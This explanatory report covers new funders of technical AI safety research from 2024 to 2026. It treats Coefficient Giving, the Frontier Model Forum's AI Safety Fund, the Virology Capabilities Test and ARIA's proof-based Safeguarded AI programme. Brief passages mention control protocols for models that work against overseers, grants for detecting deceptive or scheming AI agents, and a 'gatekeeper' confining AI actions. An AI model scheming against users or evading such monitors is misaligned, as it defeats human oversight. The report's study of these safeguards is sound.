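# New Institutional Funders of Technical AI Safety Research, 2024–2026

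## Who paid for technical AI safety research before the new funders

Technical AI safety research is research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend and on measuring or limiting their dangers. The term excludes policy work, advocacy and training programmes, though many organisations do some of each and many donors pay for all of them. Much of the research concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Other researchers write evaluations, which test what a system can do or tends to do, including dangerous things such as attacking computer networks. Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, also lists control protocols, which are meant to keep a model safe to use even if it works against its overseers,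 and methods that stop users from getting a model to ignore its restrictions.

For most of the field's history, researchers outside the AI companies depended on one grantmaker, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Between 2024 and 2026 other institutional funders appeared or grew, including two British state programmes, a fund that AI companies set up together, and the nonprofit behind OpenAI.

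### What the money pays for

Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, updated in January 2025 to include 2024 grants, puts the full cost of a researcher at about twice gross salary. Payroll taxes, health insurance and retirement benefits add roughly 30%, and office space, travel and computing make up the rest. McAleese found from tax returns that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent 1.6 times its wage bill in total, and Redwood Research 3.3 times. Computing probably explains some of the difference, since Redwood runs experiments on AI models and the institute has mostly done mathematics.

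Outside researchers also have to buy access to the models they study, because the leading companies keep their best models on their own servers and sell access through a programming interface, or API. Some grants therefore consist only of API credits, which are prepaid use of a model.

AI companies also paid for safety research. McAleese estimated that four of them (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller Conjecture) spent $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. He multiplied the likely size of each safety team by the likely cost of a researcher, and thought the result was low because the companies probably use far more computing than nonprofits do. The estimate is also old, since his table lists Anthropic with only 164 employees. Still, it suggests that the companies' spending was of the same order of magnitude as the largest outside funder's.

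Companies' incentives are the usual explanation for why they underfund safety research. Coefficient Giving (2025), in *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, argues that a company that advances AI capabilities collects the reward quickly and for itself, while the risks are uncertain, distant and fall largely on other people. Competition then pushes each company to spend less on safety than would be good for everyone. Some research may therefore have no commercial sponsor, although companies do useful safety work. McAleese credits OpenAI with inventing reinforcement learning from human feedback, the training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers, and Anthropic with significant work in interpretability. Outsiders can also build tests for the companies' products. Percy Liang at Stanford University used Coefficient Giving's money to create Cybench, a set of cybersecurity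 tasks that evaluators now use on leading models before release.

### The position in 2023 and 2024

Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and the software company Asana. According to GiveWell (2017), the partnership became an independent organisation in June 2017. By then it had been making AI safety grants for two years. Its staff find and recommend projects, and Good Ventures supplies most of the money.

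McAleese worked mainly from the grant databases of the large funds. He counted work aimed at the risks of advanced AI, including the risk of human extinction, and left out research on fairness, privacy, disinformation and jobs. For 2023 his main figures are these:

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2023 | Median AI safety grant, all years | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $46 million | $257,000 | Good Ventures |
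| Survival and Flourishing Fund | about $30 million | $100,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Long-Term Future Fund | about $4.3 million | $25,000 | individual donors, Coefficient Giving |

Coefficient Giving's share of that total is 57%. The US National Science Foundation also announced $10 million of safety grants for each of 2023 and 2024. Including its 2023 grants lowers Coefficient Giving's share to about 51%, although Coefficient Giving provided $5 million of the foundation's $20 million. For 2024, McAleese's table in the comments on his survey lists $63.6 million from Coefficient Giving out of $111.2 million, again 57%. The match is partly coincidence, because the 2024 total includes more funders.

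Benjamin Todd, who had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, similarly put Good Ventures' share of philanthropic AI safety money at more than half in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now* (2024). "Somewhat over half" therefore seems a reasonable summary, but the share depends on what one counts. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that climate philanthropy, at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, was about 20 times as large as AI safety philanthropy in 2024. That would make the AI safety total $450 million to $750 million, several times McAleese's figure, so Coefficient Giving must be counting a good deal that he doesn't.

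None of these totals covers technical research alone. McAleese's $46 million for 2023 includes $6.9 million for Epoch AI, which mostly gathers data on trends in AI. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives a narrower figure of $46 million for the organisation's technical AI safety giving in 2024. The two amounts match by coincidence, since they cover different years and different kinds of work.

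The FTX Future Fund, backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was briefly a second very large funder. It opened in February 2022 and closed that November, when the exchange went bankrupt. McAleese estimates that the fund gave about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022, or 70% of what Coefficient Giving gave in all of 2023. It gave $5 million to Ought for Elicit, an AI research assistant, and $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for alignment theory. After the bankruptcy, grantees had to return many of the donations that FTX had made after 11 August 2022.

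In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, announced a $10 million fund, and in December OpenAI announced $10 million in "Superalignment Fast Grants" for academics, students and nonprofits. Together these replacements came to less than the Future Fund had given in half a year. The British government had promised far more, £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, but McAleese describes the taskforce's job as communication about risk, international coordination and regulation.

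### Why a single funder worried people

When a project depends on one funder, a single refusal can end it. Todd reports that Good Ventures often supplied 80% of a grantee's budget. If such an organisation loses that grant, it has to raise four times what all its other donors already give before it runs out of money for salaries. Todd also estimates that after Good Ventures stopped funding several categories of work, organisations in those categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and had to clear a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high as before in the fund's latest round. These are one person's rough estimates, though he had just read the applications. Technical research suffered less than some other work because Good Ventures still funded technical nonprofits such as FAR AI, though Todd thought it was probably giving them too little.

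A refusal also became harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving recommends grants and Good Ventures pays for them, but for years this division hardly mattered. A commenter on *lukeprog's quick takes*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, recalls that Good Ventures turned down approximately none of the recommendations. If Coefficient Giving declined to recommend a project, outsiders could assume that most staff thought it a worse use of money than the projects they did recommend. That inference later became unreliable. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it sometimes finds outstanding opportunities that Good Ventures chooses not to pursue, so a smaller donor who took the lack of a grant as a bad sign could be badly wrong.

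When a handful of staff decide on most of the money, they can also shape the research agenda, because researchers have a reason to propose what those staff like. According to Todd, most work in agent foundations, the mathematical theory of goal-directed reasoning, fell below Coefficient Giving's bar. That work may have deserved rejection, but it is hard to tell with one main funder, because nobody else is spending enough to show what the rejected work would have produced. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that other funders could correct its "blind spots", and says it was slow to see how much improvements in AI models had raised the value of technical safety work.

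Berger and Oehlsen would answer that the organisation has deliberately funded disagreement. It funded one group that found language models could help untrained people develop pathogens, and another that found no substantial increase in the risk of a biological attack. It also gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged the organisation's thinking about AI risk. This is decent evidence against the charge that it enforced a party line, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the same staff still chose which disagreements to fund.

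The last worry is that the fortune itself could vanish quickly, as FTX's did. Moskovitz's wealth, which McAleese puts at over $12 billion, is much more solidly based, and he and Tuna have committed to spending the vast majority of their wealth within their lifetimes. But if a few share prices fell, or the two of them changed their minds, it would still affect most of the field at once.

### What a large funder can do

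A funder with money and expert staff can move quickly and take chances on projects that look unpromising. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some students were running on the side. The programme became MATS, which trains safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts of around 100 each year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving's staff decided that technical research was short of money and people. They issued a public call for proposals, shortened their approval process and raised technical giving from $46 million to $157 million within the year. A dozen small foundations would have had trouble agreeing on such a call, and even more trouble reviewing the applications.

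But the speed of 2025 followed what Coefficient Giving's chief executive calls a "slow start". Todd attributes some of the earlier underfunding to difficulty in hiring. He says that the organisation was large and short of staff time, so it easily missed new groups needing less than $250,000, grants to individuals and anything urgent. When one funder dominates, its difficulty in hiring makes it harder for everyone else to raise money. This seems a stronger argument for a second large funder than any doubt about the first one's judgement.

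Some arguments for having more donors apply only weakly to technical work. Coefficient Giving points out that a policy group's influence depends on who funds it, so a group working on European policy benefits from identifiably European donors. But the result of an experiment on a language model doesn't depend on who paid for the computing. More funders help technical research mostly by providing extra money, a second opinion and some insurance.

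### Ways of giving

One arrangement that recurs among both old and new funders is the request for proposals, in which a funder publishes a list of the research it wants and invites applications, including from people it doesn't know. Coefficient Giving did this in *A Call for AI Safety Research*, through which it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months on anything from API credits to launching new organisations.

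A pooled fund combines money from several donors and distributes it through one selection process. Coefficient Giving turned its programme areas into pooled funds when it changed its name on 18 November 2025. Regranting means giving money to an intermediary that picks the final recipients. The Long-Term Future Fund received $3.1 million from Coefficient Giving in 2023 and passed money on in much smaller grants. Adding up every funder's grants would count regranted money twice, so McAleese subtracted it from Coefficient Giving's total in his chart.

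A donor adviser finds and assesses projects, and the donor decides which ones to fund. Coefficient Giving has always done this for Good Ventures, and by October 2025 it was advising more than 20 other donors on AI safety. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that outside donors had given more than $300 million on its recommendation over about two years, mostly for global health. This kind of advice spreads the cost among more donors but adds little independent judgement, because the same staff choose which projects to recommend.

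Figures also differ in whether they count commitments (money promised) or disbursements (money paid out). In 2021 Coefficient Giving awarded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university research centre, $11 million to cover five years. McAleese counts multi-year grants in the year they were awarded, so his annual totals vary more than the researchers' budgets did. The gap between money promised and money paid can be wider for a newly announced programme, which may have a published total but no grantees yet.

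### New entrants and older funders that grew

A new funder brings in new people to decide which research to fund. More money from an existing funder is also useful, but it does less for a researcher whom that funder has already turned down, because the funder still judges proposals in much the same way.

The new funders include the Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund and the two British programmes, Safeguarded AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the Alignment Project at the UK AI Security Institute. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, also counts because its AI safety programme is new, although the Schmidts were already giving to other work. The OpenAI Foundation is a new funder too, but OpenAI the company had already offered the Fast Grants in 2023.

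The Survival and Flourishing Fund is an older funder that has made grants since 2019. Private donor funds are harder to classify. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already paying for technical work before Coefficient Giving scaled up in 2025. Longview Philanthropy runs its funds independently but received early operating support from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving is also an older funder, and because it grew, its share of funding could stay about the same even if new funders contributed a great deal of money.

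## The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund

Of all the new funders, the AI Safety Fund has the closest ties to the AI industry. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 25 October 2023 through the Frontier Model Forum, whose members build the most capable general-purpose ("frontier") models. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt (the Forum later listed Schmidt Sciences instead) and Jaan Tallinn, the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, joined as philanthropic donors. Together, the companies and philanthropic donors committed over $10 million, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) later put the fund at $12 million. The Forum's announcements don't give each donor's contribution, so outsiders can't tell how much of the money came from the companies.

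Earlier in 2023, the companies had promised the White House to make it easier for outsiders to find and report weaknesses in their systems. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Forum called the fund an important part of keeping that promise. The fund's main purpose was therefore to pay for new evaluations and new methods of red teaming, or methodically probing a system for harmful abilities or outputs. Researchers at universities, research institutes and startups anywhere in the world could receive the money.

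### The two rounds of grants

At first, an outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran the fund through a body called Meridian Prime. The Forum explained in *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* that the first round, which began in April 2024, went to researchers the fund had approached, with no open call. Twelve recipients shared $4 million, an average of about $333,000 each. They worked on biosafety evaluations, methods for addressing dangerous capabilities and ways to identify deceptive behaviour by AI systems.

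The Forum's later updates describe two results from this period: the Virology Capabilities Test and a set of about 1,000 prompts that the company Nemesys Insights wrote to test models' knowledge of bacterial threats. Nemesys had finished the prompts by June 2025, but in December the Forum still described publication as forthcoming, pending a review of whether the material would be dangerous to release.

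Meridian opened the second round to all eligible applicants. Meridian Prime's *RFP* (2024) on biosecurity came out in November 2024, along with a call on cybersecurity. A third call followed in December on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The Forum also lists synthetic content, such as AI-generated images and text, among the round's subjects. fundsforNGOs listed biosecurity and cybersecurity grants of $350,000 to $600,000 for one year of work, with a deadline of 20 January 2025.

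The awards didn't come until November 2025. Meridian had announced in June that it was closing, and the Forum had taken over the fund. Ten months is a long wait for research on AI models, since the models an applicant proposed to test in January could easily have had successors by November.

On 11 December the Forum named the 11 successful applicants in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It had received over 100 proposals, so roughly one in ten succeeded. The total was a little over $5.2 million, which makes the average grant about $473,000, near the middle of the advertised range. The Forum published only the projects' titles, and they suggest this grouping:

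| Subject | Grantee | Project |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | California Institute of Technology | AI-driven detection of biological threats |
| Biosecurity | Faculty AI | Automated red teaming for biosecurity risks |
| Biosecurity | FutureHouse | Benchmarks for AI systems that design experiments |
| Biosecurity | SecureBio | Tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm |
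| Cybersecurity | Morgan State University | People's performance in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools |
| Cybersecurity | Nemesys Insights | A benchmark and a study of how much AI helps people, probably concerning industrial control systems |
| Cybersecurity | University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign | Risks from agents that can operate a computer |
| Agent evaluation | Apollo Research | Monitors that detect scheming by an agent without looking inside the model |
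| Agent evaluation | Institute for Decentralized AI | Oversight of networks of many agents |
| Agent evaluation | University of Toronto | The role of sanctions in regulating groups of language-model agents |
| Unclear | FAR.AI | Measuring the "safety-adversary gap" in language models |

A few of these projects could be categorized differently. SecureBio's is as much about agents as biology, and the title of FAR.AI's doesn't show which call it was submitted to. None of the titles is clearly about synthetic content. SecureBio and Nemesys had both received money from the fund before, so not all of the open call's recipients were new.

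The second round totaled about a thirtieth of the $157 million that Coefficient Giving gave to technical safety research in 2025. A fund this small can help the field mainly by backing a project that turns out to be very useful, and the best candidate so far is the virology test.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The test measures how well an AI model can help a virologist whose experiment has gone wrong. According to Chow's TIME article *Why AI models could help prevent—or cause—the next pandemic*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, built the test with researchers from the Center for AI Safety, the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC. The Forum says it supported the work through the fund, though other donors may have paid for part of it.

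Benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models, often resemble written exams. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* argues that exam questions miss much of what makes a person good at laboratory work. A virologist has to interpret ambiguous results, often by eye, and decide what to do next. Much of the relevant knowledge is tacit, because people pick it up in lab meetings and hallway conversations and seldom write it down. A model could therefore do very well on textbook questions and still be little help to someone working in the lab.

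Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, which numbered 322 in the version the Forum described in 2025. Each one describes an experimental scenario, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to *Biological weapons development*, a page on TakeOverBench, a site that tracks dangerous capabilities, a question had to concern knowledge that matters for competent lab work, be hard to answer by searching the web, and pass review by other experts. The images are original micrographs and photographs, so they are less likely to be in a model's training data. The developers left out explicitly hazardous material, but the methods are dual-use, meaning that people could apply them to good or harmful ends.

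To get a human baseline, the developers had expert virologists answer questions in their own sub-areas, with internet access. The virologists averaged 22.1%. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8%. The two scores are not quite comparable because each virologist answered only some of the questions, so the developers also compared o3 with each expert on that expert's own questions. o3 did better than 94% of the experts.

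An average of 22% for specialists in their own field looks strangely low. The marking may explain some of it. For tests of this sort, SecureBio either grades open answers against a rubric or uses multiple-response questions in which the model must select all the correct options, and guessing doesn't help much with either. Competent virologists may also disagree about some of the answers, although the reviewers should have caught the worst cases. The marking matters less for the comparison between o3 and the experts, since both faced the same questions, but disputed answers could still affect it.

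Scores have risen since. TakeOverBench gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 48%. SecureBio has tested an unreleased model that beat every other model it had tried. It now publishes its results on a dashboard that covers nine companies' models over more than three years, and reports that frontier models have passed the human baselines and are still improving.

Comparing scores over time requires care because not everyone runs the same test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full benchmark, 43 fewer than the Forum does, and uses only the 107 that don't need images. Experts scored 21.1% on these, close to their average on the original test, so the text-only questions don't seem much easier for people. They might still be easier for models, so text-only scores aren't directly comparable with o3's 43.8%.

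A high score also doesn't show that a model could help a beginner do something dangerous. The virology test measures knowledge, and a novice might not understand the model's advice or might lack the manual skill to follow it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic prevention, have funded a separate study that tests this more directly. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, novices attempt a defined laboratory procedure, one group with help from an AI model and the other with only the internet.

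Even so, the virology test has become a standard tool. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* lists it among the three publicly described benchmarks that companies use most often to assess biological risks. TakeOverBench quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5, which describes the test as shared among the major companies through the Forum. The size of SecureBio's grant isn't public, but if it was close to the first-round average of $333,000, the fund got very good value for its money.

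### Companies paying for research on their own products

The companies that gave to the fund sell the models that its grantees test, so they might favour applicants who are unlikely to embarrass them, steer the money towards convenient questions, or discourage a grantee from publishing a bad result. The risk depends largely on who picked the projects, and that changed in June 2025.

Until then, Meridian administered the fund, independently by the Forum's account, with help from an advisory committee. But the committee was to include experts from AI companies as well as outside experts and people with grantmaking experience. The Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) also said that Meridian would work in partnership with the Forum and draw on its member companies' expertise. The first round had no open call, so a critic of the companies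 who wanted a grant needed an invitation. As far as anyone can tell, the companies didn't control the selection, but they weren't far removed from it.

The handover to the Forum removed this buffer. The Forum's board has one executive each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and most of the six work on policy or public affairs. According to a copy of the AI Safety Fund's old website, the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" would help it match research spending to new safety priorities, though a sceptic would see that connection as the problem.

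It's unclear who made the final choice of the 11 grantees. Applicants sent their proposals to Meridian, but the Forum announced the awards after Meridian had said it was closing. The Forum mentions only a "rigorous review process" and doesn't name the reviewers or say whether its board approved the list. Meridian's reviewers may have done most of the reviewing before the handover. If so, the second round was about as independent as the first.

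The results offer some reassurance about the fund's independence. The virology test found that models already on sale to the public outperformed most of the specialists who took it, in a field where misuse could kill a very large number of people. No company would want to advertise that result, and the test's developers gave the story to TIME. The second-round grants also cover subjects that could reflect badly on the companies. Apollo Research is building monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users, and the Illinois group is studying the cybersecurity risks of agents like those the companies sell.

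This is good evidence that the donors didn't suppress one important finding. It is weaker evidence about the fund in general, because the Forum's updates would omit any suppressed finding. In April 2024 the fund promised to put research outcomes on its website. The Forum has not said in its announcements whether a donor may see a grantee's results early or ask for a delay. For the laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, by contrast, the Forum said that an independent board of biosafety and national security experts would review the findings to determine whether and when to release them. A similar public rule for the fund's own grants would answer much of the objection.

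The fund also paid only for research on models that companies had already deployed. Its grantees therefore couldn't use the money to study a model before release, when a bad finding would be most damaging to the developer and most useful to the public. One innocent explanation is that few outsiders have access to unreleased models, and researchers who study public ones have the advantage of not needing special access from the developer. But the rule kept the fund out of decisions about whether to release a model at all, which companies might least like outsiders to influence.

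The companies benefited from the virology test, since they now use it to assess their own models. That doesn't make it bad research, but it suggests that the conflict of interest is more likely to affect which research the fund supports than what that research finds. Companies need a good test of whether their models help with virology, so they have a strong reason to fund one. They have less reason to pay for research that could only make their products slower or more expensive to sell.

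### The money that is left

The two rounds used about $9.2 million. If the fund had $12 million, at most $2.8 million remains, since administrative costs may also have come out of the fund. The full $2.8 million would pay for about six more grants of the second round's average size. The Forum says it will spend the remainder on narrowly defined projects that address urgent obstacles to progress in AI safety and security. In late August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page still listed two rounds and no new call for proposals.

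No company appears to have replenished the fund. In 2023 the Forum called the original commitment "initial funding", which suggested that more might follow. The Forum used both "over $10 million" and $12 million for the fund's size in December 2025, so the difference between the figures isn't evidence of a new contribution. Its list of supporters that month had the same four companies and four philanthropic donors as at the launch. Amazon and Meta, which now have seats on the Forum's board, were not on it.

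The Forum probably couldn't refill the fund from its own budget. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, well short of what the second round cost. Another round of that size would need new money from the member companies or from philanthropists.

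## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British state body, so it has no AI products to protect. Parliament created it to fund research at the edge of what is technically possible. Its Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million, several times the size of the AI Safety Fund, and a much narrower aim. It mostly funds mathematics and software that people could use to prove that an AI system will behave safely in a particular job. The programme began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA is also a partner in the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute runs.

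### How ARIA funds research

ARIA appoints a programme director, who writes a "thesis" about what research could achieve, divides the work into parts and issues a call for each part. Reviewers assess the applications, but the director wants teams whose work fits together. Most grantmakers, by contrast, judge proposals one at a time. The AI Safety Fund, for example, published calls on broad subjects and picked the best applications, and none of its 11 second-round projects depended on another's success.

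The programme's first director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years on mathematical approaches to reliable AI. In the original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he expected theory researchers to reconsider their problems every quarter or even every month. He planned to judge them largely by how much they built on each other's work.

Having one director set the plan suits a project whose parts are of little use alone, such as a language for writing proofs and the software that checks them. But this arrangement makes the programme depend heavily on one person's judgement. A researcher with an excellent idea for another kind of safety work has no reason to apply, and when the director changes the plan, a whole part of the programme can end, as happened in 2025.

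### From a model to a proof

Dalrymple's case for proofs starts from the weakness of testing. Evaluators can find problems by asking an AI model a finite set of questions, but if they find none, they still know little about the questions they didn't ask. Red-teamers are more inventive, but they can't try everything either. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee covering every situation within a defined range, even if that range is infinite.

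Such a guarantee requires a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, which sets out the possible states and how one leads to the next. It also requires a safety specification, which defines in the model's language which outcomes are acceptable. Finally, it requires a proof certificate, a record that a simple program can check to confirm that the AI system meets the specification.

Take an AI system that controls batteries on a power grid. The grid's frequency rises when generators supply more power than customers use, and falls when they supply less. Suppose engineers want to keep the frequency within 0.5 hertz of its target. Call the current deviation x. Each second the controller changes the deviation by u(x), and unpredictable shifts in supply and demand change it by d. A very simple model is then:

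next x = x + u(x) + d, where d is between −0.1 and 0.1

The specification requires x to stay between −0.5 and 0.5 at all times. To prove this, it is enough to show that x + u(x) lies between −0.4 and 0.4 for every x in that range. The disturbance d can then push the deviation to 0.5 at most, so a grid that starts within its limits is still within them a second later. The same argument applies to every later second.

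A controller that halves the deviation passes easily, because x + u(x) never exceeds 0.25. A neural network is harder to check because its formula is enormous. But a program can split the range of x into thousands of small intervals and calculate, for each, the highest and lowest output the network could give. This list of intervals and bounds is the certificate. Finding a good list may take a lot of searching, but checking it takes only arithmetic. Dalrymple was therefore willing to let an untrusted AI system look for the proof, since a wrong proof would fail the check.

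Many systems also need probabilities. Suppose d stays within 0.1 except for a one-in-a-billion chance each second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the chance that the grid breaches its limits in a day is at most 86,400 in a billion, or about 1 in 11,600. Dalrymple wanted specifications of this kind, such as a ceiling on the probability that a controller harms someone who would have been fine if it had done nothing.

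Real grids have far too many variables for anyone to divide up every range like this. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, is more hopeful about neural certificates. In *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, she explains that these extend an old idea from control theory, the Lyapunov function. Roughly, this is a number that measures how far a system is from rest. If the number falls at every step, the system must settle down, and nobody has to calculate its path. For a complicated system, people can train a neural network to supply the number, then check that the number always falls.

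In the original plan, AI would help experts write the model, search for the proofs and turn a powerful general model into a controller that was easy to verify. Dalrymple called this arrangement a "gatekeeper" because it would let an AI system act only within limits that people had agreed on.

### The money and the teams

The table shows the amounts ARIA offered in its calls, and it may have paid out less. The theory figure comes from Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, a notice to applicants. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* and a second notice with the same title cover the software platform and the social research. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* gives the amount for cybersecurity.

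| Part of the programme | Money offered | Planned awards | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | up to £3.5 million in the first year | 10–16 | At least 18 projects |
| Software platform and user interface | £14.2 million | 3–6 teams | Funded |
| Social and institutional questions | £3.4 million | 2–6 teams | Six teams |
| Machine learning | £18 million | 1 organisation | Cancelled in 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | £5.4 million | about 10 teams | Allowed to finish |
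| Applications, second phase | £8.2 million or £8.4 million | 2–4 teams | Dropped |
| Cybersecurity | £20 million | 3–6 teams of builders | Eight projects, with a rolling call for more |

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for the first applications phase, gives both figures for the second. A bigger discrepancy is that the programme's parts add up to more than its whole budget. The parts that went ahead come to £46.5 million, and the £18 million for machine learning, which ARIA says it moved into tools, brings the total to £64.5 million. Either ARIA is spending less than it offered on some parts, or it has added money without changing the published total.

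The theory teams are mostly academic mathematicians and computer scientists. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Alessandro Abate at Oxford, who works on certifying AI agents, and Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham, who works on certificates for systems that involve chance. David Jaz Myers at Topos Research UK uses category theory, the study of how mathematical structures fit together, to combine different kinds of models. ARIA also funded Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", which is close to the agent-foundations work that mostly did not meet Coefficient Giving's bar for funding. ARIA now marks her project and several others as closed, which may only mean that they finished.

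The six social-research teams come from economics, law, policy, the social sciences and philosophy. They study questions such as who should decide how much risk is acceptable, so much of their £3.4 million probably falls outside technical safety research.

In machine learning, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing proposals but never made the main award. Of the projects it did fund, the closest to machine learning is probably Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey's work on a logic for verifying machine-learning systems, which ARIA counts as theory.

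HASH, a start-up, is an example of an applications team. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of the processes they described, and is now working with industrial partners. This work is useful preparation, but it is far from a real supply chain run by an AI system with a proof. ARIA had hoped some operator would be using such a system by 2028.

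### What ARIA cancelled, and why

The £18 million award was the largest single grant in the plan. In its call for applications, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA asked for a British nonprofit with excellent cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to make sure that its technology served humanity. Companies and universities could take part only by setting up or partnering with a separate nonprofit. ARIA wanted this level of security because Dalrymple thought the research would make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse. Applications were due by 1 October 2025, could be up to 50 pages long, and had to show that other funders would contribute at least £3.6 million if the applicant won.

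ARIA abandoned the selection close to that deadline. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that he would probably choose nobody. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, and the chief executive agreed. Dalrymple's reason was that AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities he had meant to fund. ARIA put the money into a more ambitious set of tools instead.

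This was probably the right decision about the research. Spending £18 million on abilities that companies are about to sell anyway would be a waste, and few funders would admit it so late in a competition. But the award was also supposed to create a secure organisation that would contain powerful AI and release only narrow, proven applications. Better commercial models don't replace such an organisation. It was also going to maintain the programme's software after 2027, and Ammann's thesis still lists maintenance among the problems the programme has to solve.

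The tools may also make AI models more capable. Dalrymple wants AI companies to train their models with them, because it is much harder to get incorrect work past a proof checker than past a set of test cases. He thinks both sides would benefit, since better models would make the tools more useful. People who think AI is already advancing too fast might object to spending public safety money this way.

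ARIA then dropped the second phase of applications, which would have applied AI in areas such as power grids and hospitals. It let the existing projects finish and considered extending a few of the best. It redirected the applications work to cybersecurity, partly because the need there was more urgent and partly because it had come to doubt the programme's original strategy. Dalrymple had hoped to convince the world that AI with proofs could be ready within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. In his simplified game-theoretic model, rival countries and companies would then have good reason to agree to use the most powerful AI only in that form. By 2026 ARIA had concluded that companies were likely to make high-risk AI openly available anyway, and that international agreement was unlikely to come in time. The programme's new goal is to make society more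 resilient to whatever kind of AI is developed.

Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director. Her new thesis came out in May 2026 with a call for cybersecurity projects. Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for the call, *ARIA*, listed £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team building verified software and £2 million to £3 million for a red team to attack it. ARIA has since said it is funding eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. If one of the eight is the red team, the awards would total between £19.5 million and £27.5 million at the advertised sizes, which is either roughly all of the £20 million or well over it. Even so, ARIA opened a rolling call in September 2026, though it may make no awards in some rounds.

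The turn to software reversed an earlier judgement. In 2024 ARIA told applicants that verified software was very well suited to its methods, but that the main programme would concentrate on physical systems because the AI community already considered verified software possible and valuable. The change is defensible because AI may now make verification possible on a much larger scale, but it moves the programme from its most unusual goal to one that other funders could more easily share.

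### Can anyone model the world well enough?

A proof about the grid controller holds only in the model. If a large power station fails and the frequency drops by 0.3 hertz in a second, the frequency could end up 0.55 hertz below target, outside the limits, even with the controller that halves the deviation. The proof would contain no mistake, but the model's limit on d would be wrong. Probabilities don't help much, because the one-in-a-billion figure came from whoever built the model, and no proof can confirm it. The problem is worse for an AI system that talks to people, because nobody has equations for how a conversation affects someone or a formal definition of all the harm it might cause. Dalrymple acknowledged that most people consider guarantees of this kind impossible or impracticable.

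His main reply was to choose the right problems. ARIA's 2024 call asked for systems that scientists already understand and can measure, and whose behaviour doesn't depend too heavily on small differences in starting conditions. The difficulty should come from the number of components. A power grid fits this description fairly well, but the call also suggested weather prediction, and weather is the standard example of a system in which small initial differences matter.

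Dalrymple also wanted teams of people to audit every model, and he wanted models to allow for unknown probabilities. Engineers could, for instance, let d be anything up to 0.3, but x + u(x) would then have to stay within 0.2, and the halving controller would no longer qualify. His last safeguard was to monitor the system in use. If measurements stopped matching the model, the monitor would flag it, and a backup controller with stronger guarantees but worse performance could take over. This works for slow changes, but a sudden failure may cause damage before the backup takes over.

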